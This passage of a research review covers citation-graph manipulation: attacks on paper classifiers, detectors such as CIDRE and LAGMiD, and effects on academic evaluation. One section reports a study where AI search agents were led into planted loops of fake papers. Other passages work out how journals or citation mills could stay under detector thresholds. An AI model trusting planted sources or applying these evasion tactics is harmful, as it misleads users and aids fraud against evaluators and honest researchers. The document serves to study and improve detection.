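| ZeroGAR, average | After training | Language model, written description | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| ZeroGAR, average | After training | Language model, numerical codes | 2.5% | 20.3% |
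| TrustGLM, LLaGA on Cora | After training | Language model | 43.1% | 46.8% |
| TrustGLM, GraphPrompter on PubMed | After training | Language model | 0.2% | 23.5% |

The studies agree that graph neural networks are more vulnerable to false links than to false text, because a paper's unaltered neighbours partly offset its misleading text. A language model usually receives the paper's full text and can give the neighbours less weight, which protects it from false links but not from false text.

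The text attacks also differed. The poisoning study introduced typing errors, substitute words and paraphrases into the training papers, tried to preserve their meaning, and left the test papers unchanged. ZeroGAR's attacker rewrote the papers that the classifier had to label, aiming to move them to another field. TrustGLM's comparison also favours the text attacks because they could query the classifier repeatedly, while the link attacks came from a surrogate GCN.

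Defences for these classifiers are at an early stage. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues retrained LLaGA with attacked texts and raised its accuracy under the same text attack from 46.7% to 67.9%. Two kinds of adversarial training against link attacks lowered its accuracy under Nettack from 50.0% to 47.6% with one and 36.5% with the other. In ZeroGAR, existing graph defences did not help consistently and sometimes lowered accuracy on clean graphs.

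### Benchmark graphs and live databases

All of these studies used copies of benchmark graphs, and none added a paper to a live bibliographic database. The closest real case is the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-generated papers entered Google Scholar, but no one tested whether those papers changed the predicted field of the works they cited.

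## Graph methods that look for manipulated citations

Graph methods can search for manipulation as well as predict a paper's field. Depending on the method, they flag single citations, papers, pairs of authors or groups of journals. A researcher who attacks the Cora citation dataset knows exactly which links are false, but nobody has such a list for the real citation record. People who build detectors therefore rely on cases that a publisher or database has already caught, or create artificial ones.

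### Authors who cite each other

In *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, Fister, Fister and Perc (2016) looked for citation cartels among authors. They turned the graph of papers into a graph of authors, in which each link records how many times one author cites another, and searched for pairs who had cited each other more than ten times.

The search easily found the cartels in an artificial network. A fixed threshold is less reliable for real authors. Two specialists in a small field may cite each other more than ten times for good reasons, and a client who buys citations doesn't have to cite the seller's papers at all. Fister and colleagues warned that a high count can never prove that a cartel exists, and that members may try to stay hidden.

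### CIDRE

Journals in the same field cite each other often, so a search for densely linked journals mostly finds research fields. Kojaku and colleagues designed CIDRE to correct for this. It first estimates how many citations to expect between two journals. CIDRE counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, because these affect the impact factor.

The estimate comes from a model that sorts journals into blocks, which roughly correspond to fields. If journal $i$ is in block $a$ and journal $j$ is in block $b$, the expected number of citations from $i$ to $j$ is

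$$\lambda_{ij}=\Lambda_{ab}\cdot\frac{s_i^{\text{out}}}{S_a^{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{s_j^{\text{in}}}{S_b^{\text{in}}}$$

where $\Lambda_{ab}$ is the number of citations from block $a$ to block $b$. The first fraction is journal $i$'s share of all the citations that its block gives, and the second is journal $j$'s share of all the citations that its block receives. Suppose there are 5,000 citations from one block to the other, journal $i$ gives 5% of its block's citations and journal $j$ receives 4% of its block's. The model then expects $5{,}000\times0.05\times0.04=10$ citations. If there are 30, the probability of so many arising by chance under the model is about one in four million.

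CIDRE calls the citations from one journal to another excessive if their number is significantly higher than expected and more than half of all the citations between them, in that direction, go to papers from the previous two years. Each journal $i$ in a group $U$ then gets a donor score and a recipient score:

$$x_d(i,U)=\frac{\text{excessive citations from } i \text{ to others in } U}{\text{all citations from } i},\qquad x_r(i,U)=\frac{\text{excessive citations to } i \text{ from others in } U}{\text{all citations to } i}$$

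CIDRE starts with all journals in one group. It removes every journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores and repeats until no more journals drop out. The remaining journals form separate groups, and CIDRE reports the groups with at least 50 citations between members.

Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. Clarivate, which now publishes impact factors, and its predecessor had suspended 22 groups of journals for excessive citations between journals. CIDRE found 12 of these groups, ten of them before the suspension. Three standard methods for finding dense communities found none of the 22. However, Kojaku and colleagues based the 0.15 threshold on the same suspensions, since every suspended recipient had received at least that share of its citations from donors.

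Clarivate had not suspended the journals in 159 of CIDRE's groups, and some of these groups had innocent explanations. Two crystallography journals required authors who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it. Without the 594 citations these two journals supplied, the impact factor of the journal that published the paper would have been 22% lower. In another group, most of the citations came from an annual bibliography in the *Keats-Shelley Journal*. Kojaku and colleagues therefore recommend using CIDRE to aid expert judgement, not to replace it.

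### CIDRE on open data

Clarivate's data are closed, so outsiders cannot check its decisions directly. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran CIDRE on OpenCitations, a free database with almost two billion citations. "Citation stacking" is Clarivate's term for concentrated citations from one journal to another. Of the journal pairs that Clarivate named for stacking between 2018 and 2023, 15 could be matched to the database, and CIDRE found none of them.

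Some of the failures are due to missing data. Some publishers do not supply their reference lists to the organisation that collects them, and these publishers own several of the donor journals in Clarivate's cases. An audit that uses open citation data cannot clear a journal if the data lack the references of the journals that cite it.

Two pairs had good data, but CIDRE still missed them. In one, the large journal *Optik* frequently cited the small *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, whose recipient score was 0.83, far above the threshold. But these were only a small part of *Optik*'s outgoing citations, so its donor score was 0.057. CIDRE removed *Optik*, which reduced the small journal's score to zero, and then removed that journal too. Lowering the donor threshold to 0.01 did not help, because the largest group grew from 28 journals to 3,056 and the pairs became part of much larger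 groups.

Mohasel Arjomandi then dropped the groups and flagged any journal with at least 50 excessive citations that made up at least 15% of its total. This rule flagged 10 of 28 journals on Clarivate's stacking lists, not counting the two that had inspired the change, but only 7% of unlisted journals of similar size. It flagged one listed journal, *Granular Computing*, every year from 2016 to 2020, before Clarivate listed it in 2023. The rule did less well on the 2024 and 2025 lists, flagging one of six newly listed journals, but six journals are too few to draw a conclusion.

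The rule flagged about 1,000 journals, only 12 of which Clarivate had listed for stacking. The others may include undiscovered stacking as well as harmless pairs, such as a scholarly society's journal and its companion. In flagged pairs, each citing paper cited the recipient journal about twice, compared with 1.3 times in similar unflagged pairs. Because these citations are spread over many papers, a measure of bulk citations, such as the citation concentration index, might miss them.

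### GLAD

CIDRE can flag two journals but cannot identify which citations between them are suspicious. *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLAD, a model trained to label individual citations. The paper defines a citation as anomalous if the two papers have little in common, the text gives no clear purpose for the citation, and the citing paper has too many citations to people or journals connected with it.

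GLAD combines a graph neural network's representation of each paper with eight facts about the citation, including whether the citing and cited papers share an author, journal or institution, whether their authors have worked together, and whether the citation has a clear purpose. A language model classifies the purpose, after training on about 1,000 citation passages that postgraduate students sorted into categories such as criticism, comparison and use.

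Liu and colleagues call their test data simulated, but the labels come from eight real papers. Five are retracted papers from reported citation cartels, most of which cited *Cell Transplantation* heavily. The other three come from CIDRE's results and have not been retracted. One of these is the paper on crystallography software, even though citing a program one has used serves a clear purpose. Liu and colleagues therefore trained GLAD on an innocent pattern that was labeled as misconduct because CIDRE had flagged it.

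The graph contains 4,718 citations, of which 300 are labelled anomalous. In the test, GLAD caught 85.4% of the anomalous citations, and 96.8% of the citations it flagged were anomalous. Its overall accuracy was 91.3%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the test citations were anomalous, compared with 6% in the whole graph. At the same error rates, GLAD would flag about 256 anomalous citations and 124 normal ones across the whole graph, so a third of its flags would be wrong. With so few source papers, it could also score well by learning to recognise a few journals.

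### Removing links and restoring them

One method that needs no labelled examples deletes citations at random and checks whether it can restore them from the rest of the graph. Avros, Toledano Kitai and Volkovich (2025), in *Citation Steadiness Analysis with GraphSAGE Approach*, assume that genuine citations are easier to restore because many indirect connections support them. The first version, from 2023, represented papers with node2vec, which learns from random walks through the graph. The 2025 version uses GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that combines each paper's content with that of a sample of its neighbours.

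In each round, the method deletes 30% to 50% of the links and computes new representations of the papers. It counts a link as restored if the representations of its two papers have a cosine similarity above 0.95. After 500 rounds, the links with the lowest restoration rates are the most suspicious.

Avros and colleagues tested this on Cora and PubMed, which have no labels for manipulated citations. As a check, they added random links to Cora. When they added 30% more links, the number of links in the lowest of four restoration-rate bands rose from 131 to 740. Random links therefore shift the results, but the counts don't separate added links from genuine ones. Even if all 740 were added links, they would be fewer than half of those added.

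The method flagged about 80% of the links it examined as vulnerable and potentially manipulated. There is no other evidence that most citations in Cora or PubMed are manipulated. A low restoration rate may mean only that a citation connects two fields or points to a little-known paper. Avros and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles interdisciplinary work poorly.

Bought citations may be easier to restore than genuine ones. The five papers in which Ibrahim and colleagues bought citations all cited the same 18 works by another researcher. If the method deletes the link between one of these papers and one of the works, 68 three-step routes still connect the two through the other 17 works and the other four papers. About 23 of those routes would survive the random deletion of 30% of links. A seller who repeats the same block of references creates the indirect support that the method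 counts as evidence that a citation is genuine.

Toledano Kitai, Avros and colleagues (2025), in *Appraisal of Citation Reliability Using a Gan-Based Approach*, replaced the similarity threshold with a neural network that learns to tell real links from artificial ones. They too tested it on Cora, which has no labelled manipulated citations.

### PDCN and the base rate

Some detectors classify whole papers. *A paper mill detection model based on citation manipulation paradigm* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents PDCN, which detects paper-mill products in a graph built around withdrawn ones. It combines a language model's representation of each title with information from the paper's citations. On the team's own dataset, PDCN reached 81.85% accuracy and an F1 score of 80.49%.

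An accuracy of about 82% sounds useful, but its value depends on how common fraudulent papers are. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, cite an estimate that paper mills produce 2% of all journal submissions. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraudulent papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 82% of genuine ones (its specificity). These are illustrative values, not PDCN's measured ones. For 10,000 papers, the results would be:

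| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine | 1,764 | 8,036 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,924 | 8,076 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,924 flagged papers, or about 8%, would be fraudulent. If $\pi$ is the share of fraudulent papers, the general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

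The detector would have to pass 98.4% of genuine papers for half of its flags to be correct. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 29%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Two detectors that look for unusual citations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

The detector could not justify a rejection or an accusation, but it could still help an editor decide which papers to check first, because a flagged paper would be about four times as likely as an average paper to be fraudulent.

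### LAGMiD

A citation can also be suspicious because the cited paper does not support the citing sentence's claim. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built LAGMiD to find such miscitations, and describe it in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*. A language model reads the claim and the cited paper, then follows that paper's references one step further to check where the claim came from.

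Using a language model to trace the references behind every citation would be slow, so LAGMiD trains a graph neural network to imitate the language model's reasoning. In each round of training, only the 20% of citations that the network is least certain about go to the language model. Once trained, LAGMiD is about 100 times as fast as a language model that traces the references itself.

The table shows the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen miscitation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen valid citation. Guessing would give 0.5.

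| Dataset | Test citations | Source of the miscitations | GLAD | Best other competitor | LAGMiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 50 | People checked citations in journal articles | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| SciFact | 150 | Experts wrote claims, which have labels for accuracy | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| S2ORC | 712 | The team added false citations | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

LAGMiD had its best result on the smallest test set, where each citation makes up 2% of the total. Wu and colleagues describe all three datasets as real-world benchmarks, but they created the anomalies in S2ORC by adding citations to collaborators' papers, papers in the same journal and unrelated papers in other fields. GLAD looks for similar patterns, which may be why it came second on S2ORC.

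Miscitation and manipulation overlap only partly. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 25% of citations in the scientific literature contain inaccuracies, and many of these are probably honest mistakes. A paid citation may accurately support an uncontroversial sentence. LAGMiD would also have had little to check in the papers containing the citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought, because the text of those papers never mentioned most of the references.

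### Trust-aware cartel ranking

In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) returned to searching for dense groups, but added information about why papers cite each other. They used 500,000 computer science papers with 4.87 million citations. A language model sorted about 206,000 citations by purpose, and a smaller model trained on these labels sorted two million. The smaller model's labels matched the language model's 77.5% of the time.

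Each citation purpose has a trust weight, from 1.0 for using a method to 0.2 for background and 0.1 for a token mention. The team divided the graph into communities and scored each on six features. These include how far its internal citations exceed the expected number, how many of them are superficial, and how much its papers' PageRank falls when the trust weights are applied. The team then put the six feature scores on a common scale and averaged them to get the final score.

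The top community has 1,079 papers with 8,603 citations among them, 254 times the expected number. Small communities easily reach high ratios. A community with a share $f$ of all papers and an average number of citations per paper has a ratio of $\rho/f$, where $\rho$ is the share of its citations that stay inside it. Here $f$ is about 0.2%, so a specialty of this size with no manipulated citations would also reach 254 if 55% of its citations stayed inside.

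The purpose labels add little in this case. Gupta and colleagues classed 64% of the community's labelled internal citations as superficial, meaning background or token mentions, compared with 58% of all labelled citations. The second-ranked community has 22,125 papers, which suggests a large research area more than a coordinated cartel.

The team did not test its ranking against confirmed cartels. In one test, it compared simpler scores with its own final ranking, which shows that the features affect the ranking but not that the ranking is correct. In another, it deleted all the citations inside each of the top five communities. This disconnected about 6% of papers from the main part of the graph, while deleting the same number of citations at random disconnected less than 0.1%. Deleting the citations inside an honest specialty could have the same effect. The team presents the ranking as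 a list of communities for people to inspect, not as evidence of misconduct.

### Reference lists written by language models

Most of these detectors assume that manipulation changes the shape of the graph. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, tested whether reference lists from a language model change that shape. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers, asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, and kept only the references that existed.

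For each paper, they built one small graph from its real references and another from the suggested ones, including the citations among the references. They made the two graphs the same size and ignored the direction of links. They built a third graph from random references in the same field. They then trained classifiers to tell the graphs apart, first using structure alone and then using the meaning of the titles and abstracts. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, received summaries of each graph, while four graph neural networks received the graphs themselves.

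| Comparison | Information | Random forest | Graph neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4o | Structure | 61% | 52–58% |
| Human and GPT-4o | Meaning | 83% | 93–94% |
| Human and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Structure | 54% | 50% |
| Human and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Meaning | 77% | 94–95% |

Structure distinguished the models' reference lists from human ones only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. It distinguished random references from human ones with 90% accuracy in the GPT-4o experiment. The language models had suggested works that cite one another much as the references in a real paper do. A seller could therefore ask a language model for plausible references and add a few paid ones, and a detector that uses only links might not flag the list. Mobini and colleagues did not test such mixed lists.

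The differences in meaning were partly specific to each model. When Mobini and colleagues trained the neural networks on GPT-4o's lists and tested them on Claude's, accuracy fell to between 68% and 80%. Neither model's lists were designed to avoid detection. The study covered only references that the models recalled from training, and a model with a search engine might produce different ones. Even a correct result would show only how someone chose the references, since an honest author may also ask a language model for suggestions.

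### Manipulators who adapt

None of these detectors has a published test against a manipulator who knew how the detector worked. The table lists the closest equivalent for each.

| Detector | Labels or other check | Nearest equivalent to an adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Fister and colleagues' search | Artificial network | None |
| CIDRE | Suspended journals | Comparison with later suspensions |
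| GLAD | Citations connected with eight papers | None; the experiments compared models and settings |
| Link removal and restoration | No labelled manipulation | Randomly added links, in the GraphSAGE version |
| PDCN | Withdrawn paper-mill papers | None in the published summary |
| LAGMiD | Human judgements and added citations | Three fixed types of false citation |
| Trust-aware ranking | No confirmed cartels | Deletion of suspicious links |
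| Mobini and colleagues' classifiers | Lists from two language models | A change of language model |

The omission matters because manipulators change their methods. Mohasel Arjomandi cites earlier research showing that journals can move from excessive self-citation, which is easy to see, to citation stacking. Adaptive attacks also defeated many graph neural network defences that had looked strong in ordinary tests.

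Journals can adapt to CIDRE's published rules with little effort. If a journal receives 851 genuine citations and a partner adds 149, its recipient score is 0.149, just below the threshold. CIDRE then removes the journal from its group, but the journal's impact factor still rises by 17.5%. To add more, the partner can include one citation to an older paper for every citation to a recent one. No more than half of the citations then go to recent papers, so CIDRE does not classify them as excessive, however many there are. Mohasel Arjomandi's variant uses the same condition, so it has the same weakness.

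A citation mill could also lower its clients' citation concentration indexes at no extra cost by rearranging its orders. Suppose 50 clients each want 50 citations, and each fake paper has room for 50 paid references, so the mill needs 50 papers. It could give each client ten citations in each of five papers, but this leaves large blocks of references to the same author and gives each client an index of 5, counting only the paid citations. If every paper instead cites one work by each client, the index falls to 1. The reference lists need not be identical, because the papers can cite different works by each client. All 50 papers would still cite the same 50 authors, but a detector would have to check for that pattern.

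A proper adaptive test would start with a manipulator's goal, such as 50 more citations for a client, and the available means, which are mostly limited to publishing new papers. The tester would give the manipulator the detector's rules or a working copy, then search for the smallest set of papers that achieves the goal without being flagged. The test would measure the effort required, such as the number of fake papers needed per undetected citation, at a fixed rate of false alarms on genuine papers. After the defender retrained the detector on these papers, the tester would have to repeat the search.

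Some traces should be harder to hide than others. Reordering a reference list is easy, but Porter and McIntosh argue that paper mills cannot easily fake a normal history of collaboration. People who buy a place on a paper usually do not know their co-authors and rarely publish with them again. Suppose a researcher buys places on five papers, each with four different co-authors, and none of these 20 co-authors publish together again. Of the 190 possible pairs among them, only 30, or 16%, have published together. In a stable research group, the share would be much higher. To imitate one, a mill would have to sell places to the same people repeatedly or pay established researchers to take part, which Porter and McIntosh think could make the business unprofitable. An adaptive test could measure how much this would cost the mill.

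A test with planted citations would at least have reliable labels, because the tester would know which citations were false. Labels from retractions and suspensions cover only manipulation that someone noticed, so undetected manipulation in the same data is labeled honest. A detector trained on these labels may learn to ignore the manipulation methods that best avoid notice. Even a better detector would not prove that anyone paid for citations, because the graph does not record payments, as Ibrahim and colleagues pointed out.

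## What manipulation does to academic evaluation

Manipulating a citation graph can mislead evaluators by inflating the citation count of a paper, researcher or journal. It can also put a paper in the wrong field, so that evaluators judge its count by the wrong standard. It can push papers up search results and recommendations, and it can make innocent researchers look as if they bought citations. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

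| Route to a wrong judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inflated count | Documented in databases that evaluators use |
| Wrong field label | Shown on benchmark graphs; no documented case in an evaluation |
| Distorted recommendation | Modelled, and tested with retracted papers as stand-ins |
| False accusation | Suspected buyers who deny involvement; no proven case of planted citations |

### Inflated counts

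Some institutions ask for extra citations openly. Retraction Watch obtained a 2022 memo in which the president of Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia mentioned a rule that each paper should cite three or four relevant publications, to raise the university's citation total. At a university that publishes 1,000 papers a year, such a rule could add as many as 4,000 citations a year. With only three or four in each paper, a search for bulk citations or identical reference lists would probably miss them.

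Other cases need only one person. Retraction Watch also describes a postdoctoral researcher in China who uploaded ten short documents to the preprint server TechRxiv in two days. In five of them, the researcher was an author of all 37 works in the reference list. The researcher's Google Scholar citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024, and their h-index reached a level typical of a senior academic.

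False citation counts therefore exist in a database that many academics consult when they hire and promote, according to the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues. Committees seldom publish their reasons, so it is harder to document that a false count led a committee to choose the wrong person.

### Wrong field labels

Authors in some fields cite far more papers than authors in others, so evaluators often use a field-normalised score, which is a paper's citation count divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 12 citations scores $12/24=0.5$ in a field that averages 24 and $12/6=2.0$ in a field that averages 6. Changing the paper's label from the first field to the second therefore raises its score as much as 36 more citations would in the first field.

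The benchmark attacks count every wrong label equally, so they do not measure this kind of harm. Moving the paper from a field that averages 24 to one that averages 22 raises the paper's score only from 0.50 to 0.55. To gain substantially, a manipulator would have to move a paper to a field with a much lower average.

Whether that is possible depends on how a database assigns fields. Clarivate sorts journals into subject categories, and a few fake citations to one paper do not change its journal's category. By contrast, OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, uses software to assign each paper a topic based on its title, abstract, journal and citations. The Leiden Ranking, which compares universities, clusters papers into about 4,000 fields based on the citations between them.

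In principle, false citations could affect a field label in either system. Authors have the most direct influence because they choose their own papers' references. But neither system works like the GCNs in the benchmark experiments, so those results can't be used to estimate how many false links would change a label. There is no documented case of anyone attempting this. Someone who can buy citations benefits from the higher count without having to work out how the database assigns fields.

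Bought citations can also distort field-normalised scores without changing any labels. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers with an average of six citations, and 50 of them gain 40 bought citations each. The average rises to eight, and the normalised score of a paper with 12 citations, none of them bought, drops from 2.0 to 1.5.

### Distorted recommendations

Some software suggests references for a manuscript based partly on which papers cite each other. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-CR*, studied how someone could promote a paper in such a system by adding fake papers to its database. The fake papers all cite the same target works, but each has its own set of genuine references. This resembles the pattern Ibrahim and colleagues found when they bought citations.

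In their model, the probability that a manuscript cites a paper at distance $d$ is $e^{-\gamma d}$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls. A fake paper near the manuscript creates a shortcut to the target. With $n$ fake papers, the relative change in the target's probability is

$$e^{\gamma\left[\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)(A-K)-\varepsilon\right]}-1$$

where $p$ is the chance that a fake paper lands in the manuscript's neighbourhood, $A$ is the usual distance to the target, $K$ is the average distance to papers in the neighbourhood, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance from a fake paper to the target.

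Gao and colleagues estimate that 50 fake papers could raise the probability by 80%, assuming $\gamma=0.1$, $A=10$, $K=3$ and $p=0.1$. This matches the formula if $\varepsilon=1$. The chance that at least one of the 50 lands in the neighbourhood is 99.5%, so the exponent is $0.1\times(0.995\times7-1)$, or about 0.6, and $e^{0.6}$ is about 1.8. If $p$ is only 0.01, they estimate that 100 fake papers would raise the probability by 40%.

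These figures are only illustrative. The assumed values give a paper at the usual distance a 37% chance of a citation before any attack, which is impossibly high for a database with millions of papers. The formula also predicts that a single fake paper would lower the target's probability by 3%, although adding a shortcut can't make the existing route longer. The error arises because the formula sends every manuscript through a fake paper, even when the original route is shorter.

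The team's recommendation method, RSA-CR, combines each paper's text with its citations. It weights citations by the authors' past collaborations and by information such as the reputations of authors and journals. The table compares it with six existing methods on a dataset that includes retracted papers. The hit rate measures how well a method finds the correct references.

| Method | Hit rate, top ten | Manipulated share of top ten |
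|---|---|---|
| Paper2vec | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| JGCF | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| SGFCF | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| LINE | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Hyperdoc2vec | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Graph2Gauss | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| RSA-CR | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Graph2Gauss recommended almost as few manipulated papers as RSA-CR, but it found few of the papers it should have recommended. RSA-CR was the only method that did well on both measures.

However, the "manipulated" papers are ones that journals retracted for fraudulent peer review. Gao and colleagues used them as a proxy because they had no list of papers with bought citations. A paper with a faked review may have received its citations honestly. RSA-CR can use authors' records of withdrawn papers, and if it did so in this test, it had information closely related to the labels. Giving more weight to well-known authors could also disadvantage honest newcomers.

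There is no documented case of fake papers distorting a live recommendation service. If it happened, removing the fake papers might not undo the effect, because authors who found a promoted paper through the service and cited it in good faith would have added genuine citations to the graph.

### AI agents among fake papers

AI agents that search the literature can also follow references into fake papers. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, using a graph of 9,878 real papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. They added fake papers, written by a language model, that cited one another in loops of two, three or five. The agents could use their tools up to ten times per task.

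In the main test, agents based on five language models reached a fake paper in 59% of runs, and about half of their paper lookups after that were for fakes. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a fake paper in 73% of runs on average, with rates from 51% to 99%.

The older models had a lower average only because of Llama 3, whose rate was 6%. Without it, they averaged 73%, the same as the newer models. Llama 3's rate was low because it rarely looked anything up. It retrieved a paper and followed a reference in just eight of 450 runs, and it reached a fake in seven of those eight.

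An agent that opens a fake paper may still recognise it as fake, so these rates don't show how often an agent would misjudge a paper or a researcher. Zhan and colleagues also changed what the agents' search tool returned. A citation mill cannot do this and would have to get its papers into Semantic Scholar. Loops are easier to detect than bought citations, because at least one paper in a loop must cite a work published at the same time or later. An agent could notice this by checking publication dates.

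### False accusations

A citation graph shows who received a citation but not who arranged it, and researchers cannot stop others from citing them. Someone could therefore plant suspicious citations to a rival's work.

Suppose a researcher has 200 citations from 200 different papers, and a rival uploads ten fake papers that each cite the same ten works by the researcher. The researcher's $c^2$-index, which Ibrahim and colleagues designed to reveal bulk citations, rises from 1 to 10. The fake papers supply 100 of the 300 citations, so the adjusted index is about 3.3, while no Nobel laureate in their study scored above 2. Those 100 citations would cost $300 at the price in the 2025 advertisement that Richardson saw. Detectors already flag many honest papers by mistake, and planted citations would add deliberate errors.

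A recent case shows how hard it is to tell a client from a victim. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* seems to cover the same set of plagiarised preprints that The Scientist described. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found that a paper citing her work was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. The copy listed six authors who did not exist, and many of its references were unrelated to its subject.

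O'Brien's colleagues looked into the researcher who appeared to benefit most. One of this researcher's conference papers had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on SSRN, Elsevier's preprint server. The researcher denied any part in them, reported noticing unusual citations in November 2025, and asked the servers to remove the papers. A second researcher, whose work the first fake paper cited many times, also denied involvement, asked SSRN to remove it, and told O'Brien's colleagues that they could ask SSRN who had uploaded it. SSRN has removed all 15 papers.

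Both an innocent researcher and a client who fears exposure might request removal, so a request does not show who was responsible. Grischa Liebel, one of O'Brien's co-authors, pointed out that someone could automate such a scheme to give a colleague fake citations. Nobody has shown that this happened here. Upload records or payments could help identify who was responsible.

People who report manipulation also take a risk. In 2023 Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Switzerland, published a blog post about conference proceedings with signs of citation manipulation. The chair of most of the conferences sued, and a court convicted Pirelli of defamation in 2025. The conferences had taken place under the name of the Association for Computing Machinery, which later began retracting papers for "citation falsification" and had retracted at least 27 when Retraction Watch reported on it. An appeals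 court has since overturned the conviction and ordered the chair to pay Pirelli's legal costs.

### Withholding impact factors

Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor if unusual citation patterns have distorted it. The number of journals affected fell from 33 in 2020 to three in 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2024), then rose to four in 2023 and 17 in 2024. It reached 20 in 2025, including four for citation stacking. These figures are a poor guide to how common manipulation is, because the rules and the number of journals change. Clarivate added 7,200 journals in 2024.

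Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives the evidence for each case. *Media Education* supplied 92% of the citations counted in its own impact factor. *Chemical Methodologies* received 17% of its impact-factor citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. Of all the citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* to *Chemical Methodologies*, 87% were to papers from the two years used to calculate the impact factor. Clarivate withheld the impact factors of both journals.

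According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a suppression lasts one year, and publishers can appeal if they have supporting data. Clarivate does not accuse the journals of wrongdoing, which is sensible because some unusual patterns have innocent causes. But a journal can lose submissions and its authors can suffer whether or not anyone intended to manipulate the figures. The Scholarly Kitchen asked in 2018 whether the rules were biased against small fields, after three journals of economic history lost their impact factors. Journals in a small field may cite one another often because there are few others to cite.

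Withholding a journal's impact factor also does little about manipulation by individuals. The journal stays in Web of Science, Clarivate's citation database, so its papers still add to the citation counts and h-indexes of the researchers they cite. Clarivate separately screens its annual list of highly cited researchers for excessive self-citation and unusual citation patterns. The November 2026 list has only 6,802 people, so these checks do not help a committee assess most candidates.

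### Removing journals and retracted papers

Clarivate can also stop adding a journal's new papers to Web of Science or remove the journal altogether, and the threat seems to have an effect. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* reports that *Heliyon* retracted more than 650 papers after Clarivate stopped indexing its new content in September 2024. Clarivate later lifted the hold. It also put a group of surgery journals on hold a week after Retraction Watch showed that one of them had inflated its impact factor by requiring authors to cite certain reporting guidelines.

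Cleaning up old papers takes much longer. Clarivate removed the journal *Bioengineered* from Web of Science in May 2025, a year after putting it on hold. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 amid investigations into suspected paper-mill activity.

The delay matters because, since 2025, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers when it calculates impact factors. In an example from its guide, a journal with ten papers and ten citations loses two citations, which lowers its impact factor from 1.0 to 0.8.

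But the exclusion covers only retractions recorded by 31 December of the year the data describe. The 2025 impact factor counts citations from papers published in 2025, so a fake paper's citations from that year still count unless its journal retracts it before the year ends. Most investigations are unlikely to finish that quickly. The new rule affected 1% of journals in its first year, and none of them lost their impact factors as a result.

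### Open reference data

Outsiders can check decisions about journals only if they have the underlying citations. Clarivate lets subscribers see which articles contribute to a journal's impact factor but, according to its guide, requires permission to use the data in published research. Open reference lists would let anyone repeat the analysis. Mohasel Arjomandi's audit missed some known cases of stacking partly because publishers had not released their reference lists.

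Open citation data probably helps investigators more than manipulators, because outsiders need the data to find added citations that manipulators already know about. But the data can contain false references, such as those added only to metadata, and a manipulator could use it to check whether a planned pattern would stand out.

Selective databases leave out genuine work as well as some fake papers. Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, O'Brien's other co-author, told Retraction Watch that computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences. Databases that leave out conference papers understate computer scientists' influence, while Google Scholar may overstate it. A large gap between a computer scientist's citation counts in Google Scholar and Scopus is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

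### The case for and against counting citations

The most direct remedy is to give people less reason to manipulate citations. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) calls on evaluators to stop using journal metrics instead of judging individual articles when hiring and promoting researchers. Clarivate also says its journal metrics are not meant for assessing papers or researchers.

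Even DORA's supporters are slow to change their habits. JMIR Publications (2026) restated its support for the declaration in the same press release that advertised an "all-time high" impact factor for one of its journals. Meanwhile, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library no longer updates its journal ranking as of 2026, according to XJTLU Library's *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026).

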